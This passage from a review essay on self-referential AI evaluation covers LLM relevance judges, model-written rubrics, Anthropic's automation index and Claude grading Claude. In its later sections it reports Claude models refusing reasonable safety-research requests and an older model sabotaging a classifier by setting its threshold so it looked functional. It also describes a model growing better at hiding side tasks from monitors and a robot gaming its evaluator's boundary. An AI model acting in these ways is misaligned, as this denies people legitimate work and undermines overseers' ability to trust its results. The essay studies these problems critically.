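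A successful run doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as correct ones. Contaminated training data can produce similar gains. Rahman and colleagues also cite evidence that methods that worked for one family of models often failed for another. Shafayat and colleagues used a single model from the Qwen family, so their results may not carry over to other models. The most useful additional control would be to train the same model with random rewards for the same number of steps and subtract its gain from the original run's gain.

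## Comparisons of model judgments and rubrics with human ones

No answer key can settle whether a web page is relevant or a summary is good, so researchers check models' judgments on such questions against people's. The comparison is valid only if the human judgments don't depend on the models.

### Test collections and pooling

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, have debated circular evaluation longest. They measure a search engine on a test collection, which consists of documents, queries, and relevance labels that record how well each document answers a query. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) dates this method to the 1960s. The best-known collections come from TREC, an evaluation campaign organised by NIST, the US standards institute. In TREC's Deep Learning tracks, assessors grade passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (contains the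 exact answer).

The 2019 TREC track had 43 queries and 8.8 million passages, which makes about 378 million possible pairs, far too many to label by hand. Assessors labelled 9,260 of them. TREC chooses the pairs by pooling, which means that assessors label only the documents that the participating systems rank highest. Evaluators usually count any other document as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for relevant documents that no participating system ranked highly.

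Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found this problem with Rank1, a recent family of re-rankers, which are models that reorder the results of a simpler search. On the 2021 queries, assessors had labelled 97% of the top-ten documents returned by RankLLaMA-7B, an older re-ranker, but only 76% of those returned by Rank1-7B. Rank1 also scored lower on mean average precision (0.272 against 0.339), which rewards a system for listing relevant documents early. Meng and colleagues think many of its unlabelled documents were relevant, but checking this would require labelling them.

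Pooling is an old form of self-referential evaluation, because the systems under test determine which documents can count as relevant. It favours systems that resemble the participating systems. One of the better arguments for using a language model as a judge is that it could label every document a new system returns.

### Close agreement on the ranking of systems

Studies of model-made labels use two measures of agreement. Cohen's κ compares individual labels, and Kendall's τ compares the rankings of systems that result from them:

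$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}, \qquad \tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of labels on which the model and the person agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. C is the number of pairs of systems that both sets of labels rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

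Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source version of Bing's method, which TREC then tried in its 2024 track on systems that search for documents before writing an answer. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels with NIST's manual ones on 77 runs from 19 teams, where a run is one system's complete set of results. The two sets of labels produced highly correlated rankings of the runs, although the human assessors were stricter. The researchers concluded that automatic labels can replace manual ones for measuring how well a run performs.

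Meng and colleagues report results for UMBRELA on the five Deep Learning tracks from 2019 to 2023. For mean average precision, τ was between 0.85 and 0.95, and for a measure that depends only on the position of the first relevant document, it was between 0.77 and 0.87. Agreement on individual labels was much weaker, with κ between 0.42 and 0.50.

Rahmani and colleagues collected 42 sets of model-made labels for part of the 2023 track and found a wider gap between agreement on system rankings and agreement on individual labels. Every set ranked the systems much as human labels did, with τ between 0.83 and 0.95, but κ on the four-grade scale was only between 0.06 and 0.29. The labels in the set with a κ of 0.06 agreed with human labels hardly more than chance would predict, yet that set's τ was 0.87.

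Both results can hold because a system's score averages over many labels. If a judge's mistakes affect all systems equally, they mostly cancel when the systems are compared, just as a constant error cancels within a GRPO group. A high τ is therefore good evidence that the judge can rank a varied set of systems, but not that it can recognise a relevant document or would score an unusual system fairly.

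### What a high correlation can hide

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, object that τ reveals little about the best systems. The arithmetic supports this, since 77 runs form 2,926 pairs and only ten of those are within the top five. If a judge ranked the top five in exactly reverse order and everything else correctly, τ would still be 0.993. But a researcher testing whether a new method beats the best existing one needs the judge to rank those top runs correctly.

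Clarke and Dietz also showed that a system can exploit a known judge. They entered the 2024 track with a run that used the judging method as the last step in ranking its results. The run came 5th under automatic evaluation and 28th under manual assessment. Moving one of 77 runs up 23 places, with the others left in order, lowers τ by less than 0.02, so the correlation would not reveal the problem.

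Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues had described this danger a year earlier in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023). They recognised that even if a good judge is too expensive to run on every document, the danger remains when a search engine uses it to reorder only a few, much as Clarke and Dietz's run did.

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Soboroff raises a deeper objection, arguing that judging and ranking are the same task because both predict relevance, so a model's labels amount to the output of another search system. If those labels are the standard, a better system loses points wherever it correctly disagrees with them.

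Human assessors also make mistakes, and a better search engine loses points for disagreeing with those mistakes. Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft found that model labels could match real searchers' preferences better than hired workers' labels did. The critics' argument therefore can't rest on accuracy alone. A stronger argument is that a developer can build the model judge into the search engine, which isn't possible with a NIST assessor.

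### Rankings built from the human labels

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested whether model judges favour model-based search. They had several language models reorder the top 100 passages found by BM25, a long-established keyword-matching method. For comparison, they built "oracle" rankings by sorting the passages by human label, then made some of these rankings worse by swapping good passages with bad ones. Gemini models judged all the rankings using UMBRELA's prompt.

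The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for the 2019 queries. Scores are higher when the most relevant passages are near the top of the first ten.

| Ranking | Score from human labels | Score from Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a fine-tuned re-ranker | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Pairwise choices by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Oracle with the best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |

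The oracle is far ahead by the human labels, but the judge scored all seven language-model rankings above it, which Balog and colleagues call a clear and substantial bias. Across all 14 rankings, τ between the human and judge orderings was only 0.08.

However, the oracle has an unfair advantage because the human labels that score it also determined its order. No other order of the same passages could score higher, and every mistake in the labels counts in its favour. Clarke and Dietz's run was related to the automatic labels in the same way. A second human assessor would probably also have given the oracle a lower score. Without one, the experiment can't show how much of the reversal comes from the judge's bias.

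The judge did much better on rankings that a search engine might use in practice. Among BM25 and the seven language-model rankings, Gemini 1.5 Pro's scores ordered 26 of the 28 pairs as human scores did for 2019, and 25 of 28 for 2020. Two of the three reversals in 2020 favoured the ranking made with Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came third by the human labels and first by the judge's. In both years, this ranking was also significantly better by the judge's scores than one made with Google's FLAN-UL2, although the human labels showed no significant difference. This is slight evidence that the judge favours its own model family among the top rankings, where Clarke and Dietz expected problems.

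Balog and colleagues found no preference for machine-written text in their model judges. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 query–passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rewrites slightly more low grades than the originals. Any preference these judges showed was for the order of the results rather than the writing style.

### Re-rankers as their own judges

Meng and colleagues had re-rankers judge their own rankings and each other's. They turned eight re-rankers from three families into judges, either by using the "true" or "false" that each generates for a document or by counting every document above a certain score as relevant. Each judge then rated nine runs, one from BM25 alone and eight in which one of the re-rankers had reordered the BM25 results.

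Every judge tended to score its own ranking and others from its model family highest. RankLLaMA-7B and RankLLaMA-13B each scored their own ranking highest and the other's second.

A judge's preference for its own ranking follows almost directly from the design. The re-ranker sorts documents by its score, and the judge labels the high-scoring ones relevant, so the re-ranker's list puts every document labeled relevant ahead of every one labeled irrelevant. No other order of those documents could do better, even if the re-ranker's scores had nothing to do with relevance.

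Judges from the unrelated monoT5 and RankLLaMA families rated each other's rankings second only to their own. They rated Rank1, which writes out its reasoning before deciding, much lower and sometimes close to plain BM25. Rank1 scored well above BM25 on human labels, even though pooling had left some documents unlabelled. All three families were trained on MS MARCO search data, so shared training data alone can't explain why two of them favoured each other over the third.

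These biased judges agreed with people quite well overall. They matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons, and on the 2022 track Rank1-14B had a τ of 0.94, compared with UMBRELA's 0.91. A developer who chose a judge by these figures could easily choose one that puts its own ranking first.

### Labels that are too generous

The human assessors at TREC 2024 were stricter than UMBRELA. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured this leniency in four open models with three to eight billion parameters. On the four-grade scale, the models graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than people did and only 5% to 12% of them lower. When the models labeled passages only as relevant or irrelevant, they overrated 19% to 45%. They were about as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones, so a developer couldn't find the errors by looking for low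 confidence.

To find out what raised the grades, Yu and colleagues added one sentence to the start of passages that both people and the models had labelled irrelevant. For the query "do goldfish grow", they added either the query itself, a sentence that mentioned its words without answering it, or a sentence that answered it using none of its words. With the query added, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were relatively unaffected. Passages with the answer added usually got only a 1 or a 2.

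Leniency toward all passages would inflate scores but mostly preserve the ranking. Leniency triggered by matching words is worse, because it favours search engines that match words. This could be why the monoT5 and RankLLaMA judges overestimated BM25 in Meng and colleagues' study, although Yu and colleagues tested different models. Larger judges tend to be more stable, so the exact rates probably don't apply to them.

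The models did better when they compared two passages. They reversed their choice in 24% to 45% of pairs when the order of the passages changed, but the choices they kept were right 85% to 93% of the time. Asking twice and discarding contradictory answers would therefore remove many errors, though it would also leave many pairs undecided.

### Whether models choose the criteria that people choose

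People define the grades in a relevance test, but a model that writes a rubric also defines what counts as quality. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) compared models' criteria with human ones using a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for four kinds of text, drawn from existing datasets that included human criteria and scores. The researchers counted how many of each model's distinct criteria corresponded to a human one. In a separate test, the models scored the texts using the human criteria.

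The middle column shows the five models' average results, first without examples in the prompt and then with them. The last column shows the range of correlations between models' scores and people's.

| Dataset | Model criteria that match a human one | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| USR, conversation | 91%, 82% | 0.77 to 0.82 |
| HelpSteer2, answers to users' requests | 87%, 88% | 0.31 to 0.65 |
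| SumPubMed, summaries of biomedical papers | 73%, 62% | −0.09 to 0.30 |
| SummEval, summaries of news | 61%, 49% | 0.24 to 0.58 |

Models largely agree with people about what makes a good conversation, but much less about what makes a good summary. On biomedical summaries, the models' scores correlated only weakly with people's, even when the models used the human criteria. GPT-4o's scores on these summaries correlated at 0.73 with its own scores under a different prompt but at no more than 0.30 with people's, so its consistency did not indicate accuracy.

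The models didn't agree with one another on biomedical summaries either. When they all applied a rubric written by GPT-4o or Llama, their agreement on a standard measure was below 0.2 for every criterion. With Llama's rubric for conversation, it was above 0.7. Siro and colleagues describe each model as having its own "evaluation dialect". When judges disagree this much, the main problem is probably noise rather than a shared error.

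A high share of model-written criteria that match human judgment can also mislead, because it doesn't account for criteria the model left out. A pharmacist would accept every criterion in the medical chatbot's ibuprofen rubric, so the rubric would score 100% despite lacking the question about blood thinners.

Omissions from model-written criteria affected judges' verdicts in *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which contains 1,147 pairs of answers where better criteria should change which answer wins. Experts wrote criteria for each pair from the instructions alone, and judges did much better with these than with models' criteria. A survey of rubric research by Chen and colleagues puts the average improvement in accuracy at 27%. According to the survey, models' criteria focused on surface features such as format and length and missed unstated requirements, such as whether a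 plan was feasible or safe. Giving the models more computation did not close the gap.

Zhang and colleagues selected hard pairs in which surface features point to the wrong answer. Criteria about format and length are most misleading on such pairs, so the gap is probably smaller on everyday questions. But reinforcement learning tends to favor answers that look better than they are, so the results on hard pairs should still concern anyone who uses model-written rubrics as a reward.

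A bad rubric can make a model judge less accurate than having no rubric would. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, cited in the survey, naively generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of model judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. A rubric directs the judge's attention to the listed criteria, while a judge without one can respond to whatever seems wrong with an answer.

Part of the problem may lie in rubrics themselves rather than in who writes them. In JudgmentBench, a study of legal work also described in the survey, scoring by rubric recovered the correct order of quality with a correlation of only 0.15, compared with 0.91 for comparing answers in pairs. But Pombal and colleagues found that direct comparison produced the strongest self-preference, so a developer whose judge is related to the policy may have to choose between a more accurate method and a less biased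 one.

Expert rubrics vary in quality too. Before comparing their generated rubrics with human ones, Tkachenko and colleagues read many of the expert rubrics in each candidate dataset and excluded many datasets as a result. That was sensible, but agreement with expert criteria then depends on which experts' rubrics the researchers found convincing.

### Criteria that change during grading

Comparisons like these treat the human criteria as fixed. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues found that people often work out their criteria while grading. Users of their tool, EvalGen, developed an evaluation together with a language model and changed their ideas of a good answer as they read the model's outputs, a change the researchers called criteria drift.

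Drift often improves a rubric, because few people could list every possible mistake in advance. A pharmacist might begin with a criterion for the correct dose, read an answer that gives the adult dose for a child, and add a criterion about age. But the rubric then depends on which chatbot's answers the pharmacist has read. If another chatbot never confuses ages but often recommends two brands of the same drug, the rubric may not cover that mistake until the pharmacist reads its answers.

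A list developed on one model's answers can therefore be stricter about that model's faults than about a competitor's. It can also miss an omission that all the answers share. If every answer leaves out the question about blood thinners, the pharmacist sees nothing that would bring it to mind, and a fluent answer may even make the topic seem fully covered. In both cases the human standard depends partly on the model, although no model wrote any of it.

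Experts who write criteria from the instructions alone, as in *RubricBench*, avoid this dependence but lose what they would have learned from real answers. Evaluators who let their criteria drift should at least reapply the final criteria to every answer. Otherwise early and late answers are judged by different standards and can't be fairly compared, which is also the problem with scores from an evolving rubric.

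Soboroff similarly writes that relevance in search depends on a person's "entire cognitive state", which changes as the person uses the system. So two honest assessors, or one assessor on two different days, can label the same document differently.

### Human labels made with a model's help

People may also get their labels from a model without saying so. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, had used a language model when asked to summarise text. Model-assisted writing has since become common elsewhere. Balog and colleagues cite estimates that by late 2024 it was detectable in up to 18% of consumer complaints about financial services and 24% of corporate press releases.

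Those figures are for writing tasks and don't carry over directly to labelling. A worker writing a summary has more to gain from a chatbot than one choosing a grade from 0 to 3. Copied grades are also harder to catch than copied summaries, because there is no text to examine.

Even moderate copying can distort the usual test of a judge, which asks whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other. Let h be the agreement between two unaided people and c the agreement between the judge and an unaided person. Suppose workers copy a share q of their labels from the same model that serves as judge, independently of one another and of how hard the item is. The researcher then observes

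$$c'=(1-q)\,c+q, \qquad h'=(1-q)^2h+2q(1-q)\,c+q^2$$

The terms in the second formula cover pairs of labels in which neither worker copied, one did, or both did. If h = 75%, c = 70% and q = 1/3, the judge's measured agreement with people rises from 70% to 80%, while people's measured agreement with each other rises only from 75% to 75.6%. The judge then appears better than a second person, although it was worse. If workers copy from a related model instead, the distortion is smaller but still inflates the judge's measured agreement, as long as that model agrees with the judge more than people do.

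Some human labels are openly made with a model's help. In one procedure at TREC 2024, assessors edited labels suggested by UMBRELA. Upadhyay and colleagues found no obvious benefit from involving humans in this way over fully automatic labelling. The suggestions may already have been good, or the assessors may have left them unchanged too often. Agreement between the suggestions and the edited labels can't show which explanation is right, but labels from assessors who judged the same documents without suggestions could.

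One team in Rahmani and colleagues' collection suspected that the human labels supplied for development differed from those in the final test, and found GPT-4o's labels closer to its own expectations. It therefore trained one version of a classifier on GPT-4o's labels and another on the human development labels. The two versions agreed with the final human labels almost equally well, with κ of 0.206 for the first and 0.211 for the second. The model's labels were an adequate substitute in this case, though both versions performed rather poorly.

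Labels made before chatbots became common, such as those from TREC's 2019 to 2021 tracks, don't have this problem. But Yu and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen those published labels during pre-training, which would also raise the models' agreement with people. New labels avoid that leak if the researchers know how the annotators produced them.

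## Observation of laboratories and of research practice

Experiments can measure what happens when a model's judgments count towards its own score, but not how often developers and researchers work this way. Outsiders can only partly observe how common the practice is. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies volunteer.

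### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development, and that measuring the speedup requires evidence from inside the laboratories. Three months later, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's research and development its Claude models carry out.

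Anthropic rates the work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement), developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work and how much of it AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned the AL rating. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August. More than 90% of the August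 work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

The second Claude can catch a mistake in the first one's report, but both may misread the records in the same way. Suppose a researcher asks Claude why a training run failed, corrects its diagnosis twice in a meeting and accepts the third version. If the written records contain only the request and the finished analysis, both Claudes might put the task at AL4, though the researcher would say AL3. Both could also understate the AI's role in a task, because people often use an AI tool without mentioning it.

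The headline figure is sensitive to such errors because most of the August work was at AL3, one level below the category Anthropic reports. If the rater put one in ten AL3 tasks a level too high, the true figure would be about 19% instead of 26%.

The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the level. If the rater was equally prone to promote AL3 tasks in February, a total below 1% means there was little AL3 work to promote then. So either the work that Claude leads or the work just below that level grew a great deal. This assumes that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. Its task list comes from July, so the February figure may depend on a reconstruction of how people had done those tasks five months earlier.

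Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% figure is so far the company's own claim, and the press reports don't make clear whether anyone compared a sample of Claude's ratings with those of the people who did the work. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators, whose duties would include monitoring key metrics.

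Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors the roughly 30,000 AI agents that do this work at any one time. An automated system checks each action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The people who read these 50 can tell whether the flags were justified, but not how many harmful actions went unflagged. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions, and only a human check of randomly chosen unflagged transcripts could show which.

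### Claude and its own evaluation software

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, acknowledges that staff used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it. They also had it analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. The same month, OpenAI gave a similar account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped to build and test itself.

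Anthropic worries mainly about deliberate interference, in which a model with harmful goals alters the tests that should expose those goals. It considered this risk insignificant for Opus 4.6, partly because it thought its training methods were unlikely to produce such goals and because it had found no evidence of them. The second reason is somewhat circular, since successful interference would also remove the evidence. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford, a commentator on AI policy, who listed among his main concerns how much of the evaluation was done by Opus 4.6 and other Claude models.

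Anthropic tested for sabotage in a closely related task by asking models to write a classifier, a program that flags certain items, for a purpose it expected them to dislike. Opus 4.6 never sabotaged the program. The older Opus 4.1 did so 0.8% of the time, once by setting the threshold so high that the classifier would appear to work but produce no useful results. Anthropic also reran 9,000 past coding requests from its staff with Opus 4.6 and found no sabotage. It concedes that the classifier scenario was contrived. It also found that Opus 4.6 had become better at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors, which makes the clean results less reassuring.

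Honest mistakes are probably the more common problem. Test software might have two bugs, one that rejects correct answers ending in a full stop and another that accepts an empty file as a finished program. The first causes surprising failures, so an engineer asks Claude to investigate and Claude fixes it. The second raises the score, so nobody has a reason to look for it. The model's score then rises because only the bug that lowered it was fixed, as in the earlier example of experts who rechecked only the questions a model had failed.

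Human programmers working alone would also tend to fix the first bug and miss the second. But when the model under test helps decide which failures were due to flaws in the test, it may misread the task the same way it did when taking the test. Anthropic's disclosure includes no figure for how much the repairs changed any score. The effect could be zero or several points, or negative if Claude introduced new bugs.

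Pressure to hand this kind of work to models is likely to grow. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* that human review has become the bottleneck as Claude writes more of Anthropic's code. Anthropic warns that teams may accept changes to evaluation code without fully understanding them.

### Claude as the grader of Claude

Anthropic's safety assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 relied heavily on an automated audit in which Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed transcripts of the new model's behaviour. Using the previous model avoids strict self-grading, but both models belong to the same series.

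Anthropic tested whether Claude models used as graders favoured Claude. The graders scored transcripts of AI agents at work from 0 to 10 for safe behaviour. In some transcripts, the agent had done something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed each transcript either to Claude or to another company's model, but all of them came from a model that was not one of the graders being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 gave noticeably higher scores when the label was "Claude", especially if the prompt reminded them that they were Claude. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points.

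This is useful evidence that the label had little effect on the grader Anthropic used. As Anthropic notes, the test didn't measure whether a grader can recognise its own work without being told. It also couldn't reveal a shared blind spot, such as both models regarding it as normal to delete files without asking. To find one, people would have to mark the unacceptable actions in transcripts by Claude and by other models, then count how many Opus 4.5 missed in each group.

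The practice continued with the next model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, hugobowne reports that, according to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 served as a grader and transcript reviewer. It was also one of several judges that scored proofs for the USAMO, a mathematics olympiad for school students. If each model grades the next, a mistake that persists across generations may never be checked against a different standard.

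If a developer names the grader, readers can at least ask such questions. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic names Opus 4.5 as the judge in a test of whether models would help produce fake science. But in its account of how an internal benchmark of financial work was scored, it describes the rubrics without saying who or what applied them.

Outsiders ran some of the evaluations, including the ARC Prize Foundation's reasoning test and a finance benchmark from the company Vals AI. The most instructive outside result came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its testers told Anthropic that two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, refused some requests to help with safety research. Anthropic's staff had noticed only that they occasionally needed to reword a prompt. The company then reproduced the problem and found that the Claude 4.5 models refused about 60% of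 a set of reasonable requests. Opus 4.6 still refused 14%, including a request to make evaluation prompts harder to distinguish from real use. The case shows that people who use a model every day can become accustomed to its faults, though Claude's grading did not cause the original oversight.

### A survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Automated tests were meant to show that a model fell below this threshold, but Opus 4.6 had reached most of the cut-off scores, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the employees believed that the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its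 work.

This is weak evidence even of opinion inside the company. If the 16 were a random sample, a unanimous "no" would still be compatible with up to about 17% of all staff saying "yes". The 16 also had no answer key for the question and worked for the company whose model they were assessing.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument that Anthropic built on this survey in its February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It added that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully, a possibility that Anthropic's argument left out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"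 section* explains that Anthropic relied so heavily on the survey because the model had saturated most of the autonomy tests, scoring too high for them to be informative.

The review shows that replacing a model's verdict with a person's isn't enough to produce a good reference, because the errors of 16 colleagues may be large even if they are unrelated to Claude's. It doesn't establish that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, since an inadequate argument can still have a true conclusion.

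### Categories drawn from a model's own conversations

Developers also use models to study how people use them. For its Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) showed Claude anonymised transcripts from November 2025 and asked how complex the tasks were, how much autonomy users gave Claude, and whether Claude succeeded.

Readers often can't answer that last question from a transcript. If a patient says thank you for an answer about ibuprofen that omits the warning about blood thinners, Claude would probably count the conversation as a success, and so might many human readers who aren't pharmacists.

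Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate falls as tasks become longer, much as it does on well-known benchmarks of long tasks. This partly supports the measure, because grades unrelated to real success would be unlikely to follow that pattern. But a lenient grader could produce the same pattern. If Claude truly succeeds at 80% of short tasks and 50% of long ones, a grader that recognises every success but also accepts half the failures will report 90% and 75%, a fall of 15 percentage points instead of 30.

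Anthropic then uses the success rates to estimate the share of each occupation's work that Claude can perform. Any leniency carries over into that estimate and matters most for occupations with difficult tasks. In this example, leniency adds 10 points to the success rate for short tasks and 25 for long ones, so a developer couldn't correct the estimates by subtracting the same amount for every occupation.

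In the Economic Index, people chose the questions. Anthropic's Clio and *Values in the Wild* projects go further and have a model derive categories from conversations. Clio's categories are topics, and those in *Values in the Wild* are values that Claude expresses. A person can check the categories by reading some conversations and judging whether the names fit. This can catch a misleading name but, like a line-by-line check of a model-written rubric, it can't catch an omission.

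Such categories would affect later evaluation if developers used them to decide what to test. Suppose a model sorts thousands of medical conversations into "dosage", "side effects" and "when to see a doctor", and puts every question about combining drugs under "dosage". A developer who writes 50 test questions for each category might write none about combining drugs. The test would then miss the ibuprofen problem, even if a pharmacist had written the answer key for every question. The job estimate is a documented case of Claude's judgments being used in a later measure, but it is unclear whether any laboratory has built a benchmark on categories that its own model derived.

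### What researchers use to test self-improving systems

Academic papers are easier to count systematically than company documents. Chen and colleagues, whose model of shared errors appeared earlier, searched arXiv, a public archive of research papers, for work on "recursive self-improvement", the idea that an AI system's improvements help it make further ones. They found 173 records up to 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 described an experiment with a working improvement loop, and in 90 of those the researchers called their own system recursively self-improving.

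Of the 90, 81 (90%) tested the final system at least partly on something beyond the tasks used in development. Only 54 (60%) reported a test on tasks that had not been used to select anything. Of the other 27, 14 also used their test tasks for selection, such as choosing the best version to report, five kept only part of the headline result separate, and eight didn't explain how the test related to the loop.

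Repetition was much rarer. Twenty studies (22%) ran the whole loop at least twice and audited the outcomes, while 66 reported a single run or didn't give the number. A single run can mislead, as Zhou's repeated runs with Gemma showed, though the expense of training runs makes the lack of repetition understandable.

In 34 of the 90 studies, the signal that guided development included judgments by the system itself or by another model. In 20 of those 34, it included the system's own judgment. In 14 studies, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those studies reported no fixed outside reference to control the changes.

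The graders of the final tests depended largely on the type of task.

| Grader of the final test | Studies of tasks with checkable results | Studies with open-ended or mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program, simulator or environment | 33 | 0 |
| Reference labels | 24 | 0 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Model judge from another family only | 0 | 4 |
| Several kinds of grader | 4 | 15 |
| No test beyond the development tasks | 4 | 5 |
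| Total | 65 | 25 |

In most of these studies, the final score did not come from a model's judgment. The problem is concentrated in the 25 studies of open-ended or mixed tasks, only one of which used only human graders. The studies with several kinds of grader are hard to interpret as a group because they range from human preference studies to panels that include the system's own evaluator.

The table records what kind of grader each study used, but not how many mistakes the grader made or whether the development judge made the same ones. The codebook also has no item for who wrote the test questions, so the census can't show how often models supplied them. Earlier surveys of machine-learning papers looked for other weaknesses. One that Chen and colleagues cite examined 769 machine translation papers and found that researchers increasingly relied on differences in an automatic score, without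 human evaluation or significance tests.

### Cases from the census

The clearest example of a grader affecting its own system's result comes from the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a system whose agents and evaluators improve together. Its evolved prover, an agent that writes mathematical proofs, beat a human-designed baseline when the scoring panel included a grader that had evolved in the same system. When Chen and colleagues removed that grader, the prover scored 4.03 and the baseline 4.08, which they describe as a match.

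Removing one judge eliminated the claimed advantage, so the original comparison was not robust. The evolved grader could still have been right. The system checked each replacement evaluator against fixed labels before using it, and the evolved grader's scores may have reflected real strengths that the other judges missed. Expert scores for the same proofs could help determine whether they did.

In another system, MASS, a single model acted as agent, evaluator and optimiser. One of the two external judges had also written the synthetic tasks, so the external assessment wasn't fully independent of them. The judges' scores improved, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests did not. The most likely explanations are that the judges rewarded something other than correctness, or that the system gained a real skill which those two benchmarks don't require.

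Only 26 of the 90 studies published enough results for Chen and colleagues to check whether development gains carried over to a separate test. In 22 of those 26, at least one development gain carried over only partly, later reversed or failed to appear at all. That proportion isn't a failure rate, since researchers have more reason to publish both scores when they differ. Across all 114 studies there were 24 such cases, six of which concerned a baseline, a rejected candidate or a variant of the main method.

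Many of the gaps also have nothing to do with a model judging itself. In a project that trained a model to read electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, errors on the feedback set fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds, while the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4. A robotics project accepted new skills over 123 rounds, yet its robot never completed the target task. Its evaluator counted an object as reached once the robot was inside a sphere around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on the sphere's surface. Narrow feedback can produce the pattern seen in the electrocardiogram project, and a badly drawn boundary produced the one in the robotics project, so adding up the gaps from all the studies would not measure the effect of self-referential evaluation.

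The search covers only papers that use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", so it misses work on the same mechanism under other names, such as Zhou's self-play study. To see whether the pattern held elsewhere, Chen and colleagues coded 20 representative works that another survey had selected, only two of which had appeared in their own search. Nineteen tested the final system at least partly on separate tasks, and five audited repeated runs.

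### A model as first coder

The census itself depended on a language model, which read each paper and proposed a code for each of 30 items, with a pointer to the supporting passage. A person who hadn't seen these codes then coded a random sample of 30 studies. The two sets of codes differed in 177 of 900 cases, and a third reader settled each difference without knowing which code came from the model. The third reader chose the person's code in 174 cases and the model's in three.

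The model's mistakes didn't cancel out. In the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible, it was too lenient on some items. It marked 66% of the studies as having tested on tasks unused for selection, but the settled figure was 41%. It marked 17% as making claims that went beyond the tested setting, but the settled figure was 55%. It was too strict on other items, for example marking 7% as having run a control with shuffled or useless feedback when the settled figure was 28%.

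Chen and colleagues responded by clarifying their rules and having the assistant recode the affected items. In the sampled studies, the assistant's new figure for tests not used for selection was also 41%, but disagreements over those same studies had prompted the new rules. In the other 85 studies, its figure was still 64%. The headline figure of 60% is therefore probably too high. Among the 22 sampled studies that called their own system self-improving, the settled share was 45%, with a wide margin of error because the sample is so small. The figure for audited repeat runs is less doubtful because it was low in both groups, at 14% in the sample and 25% in the other studies.

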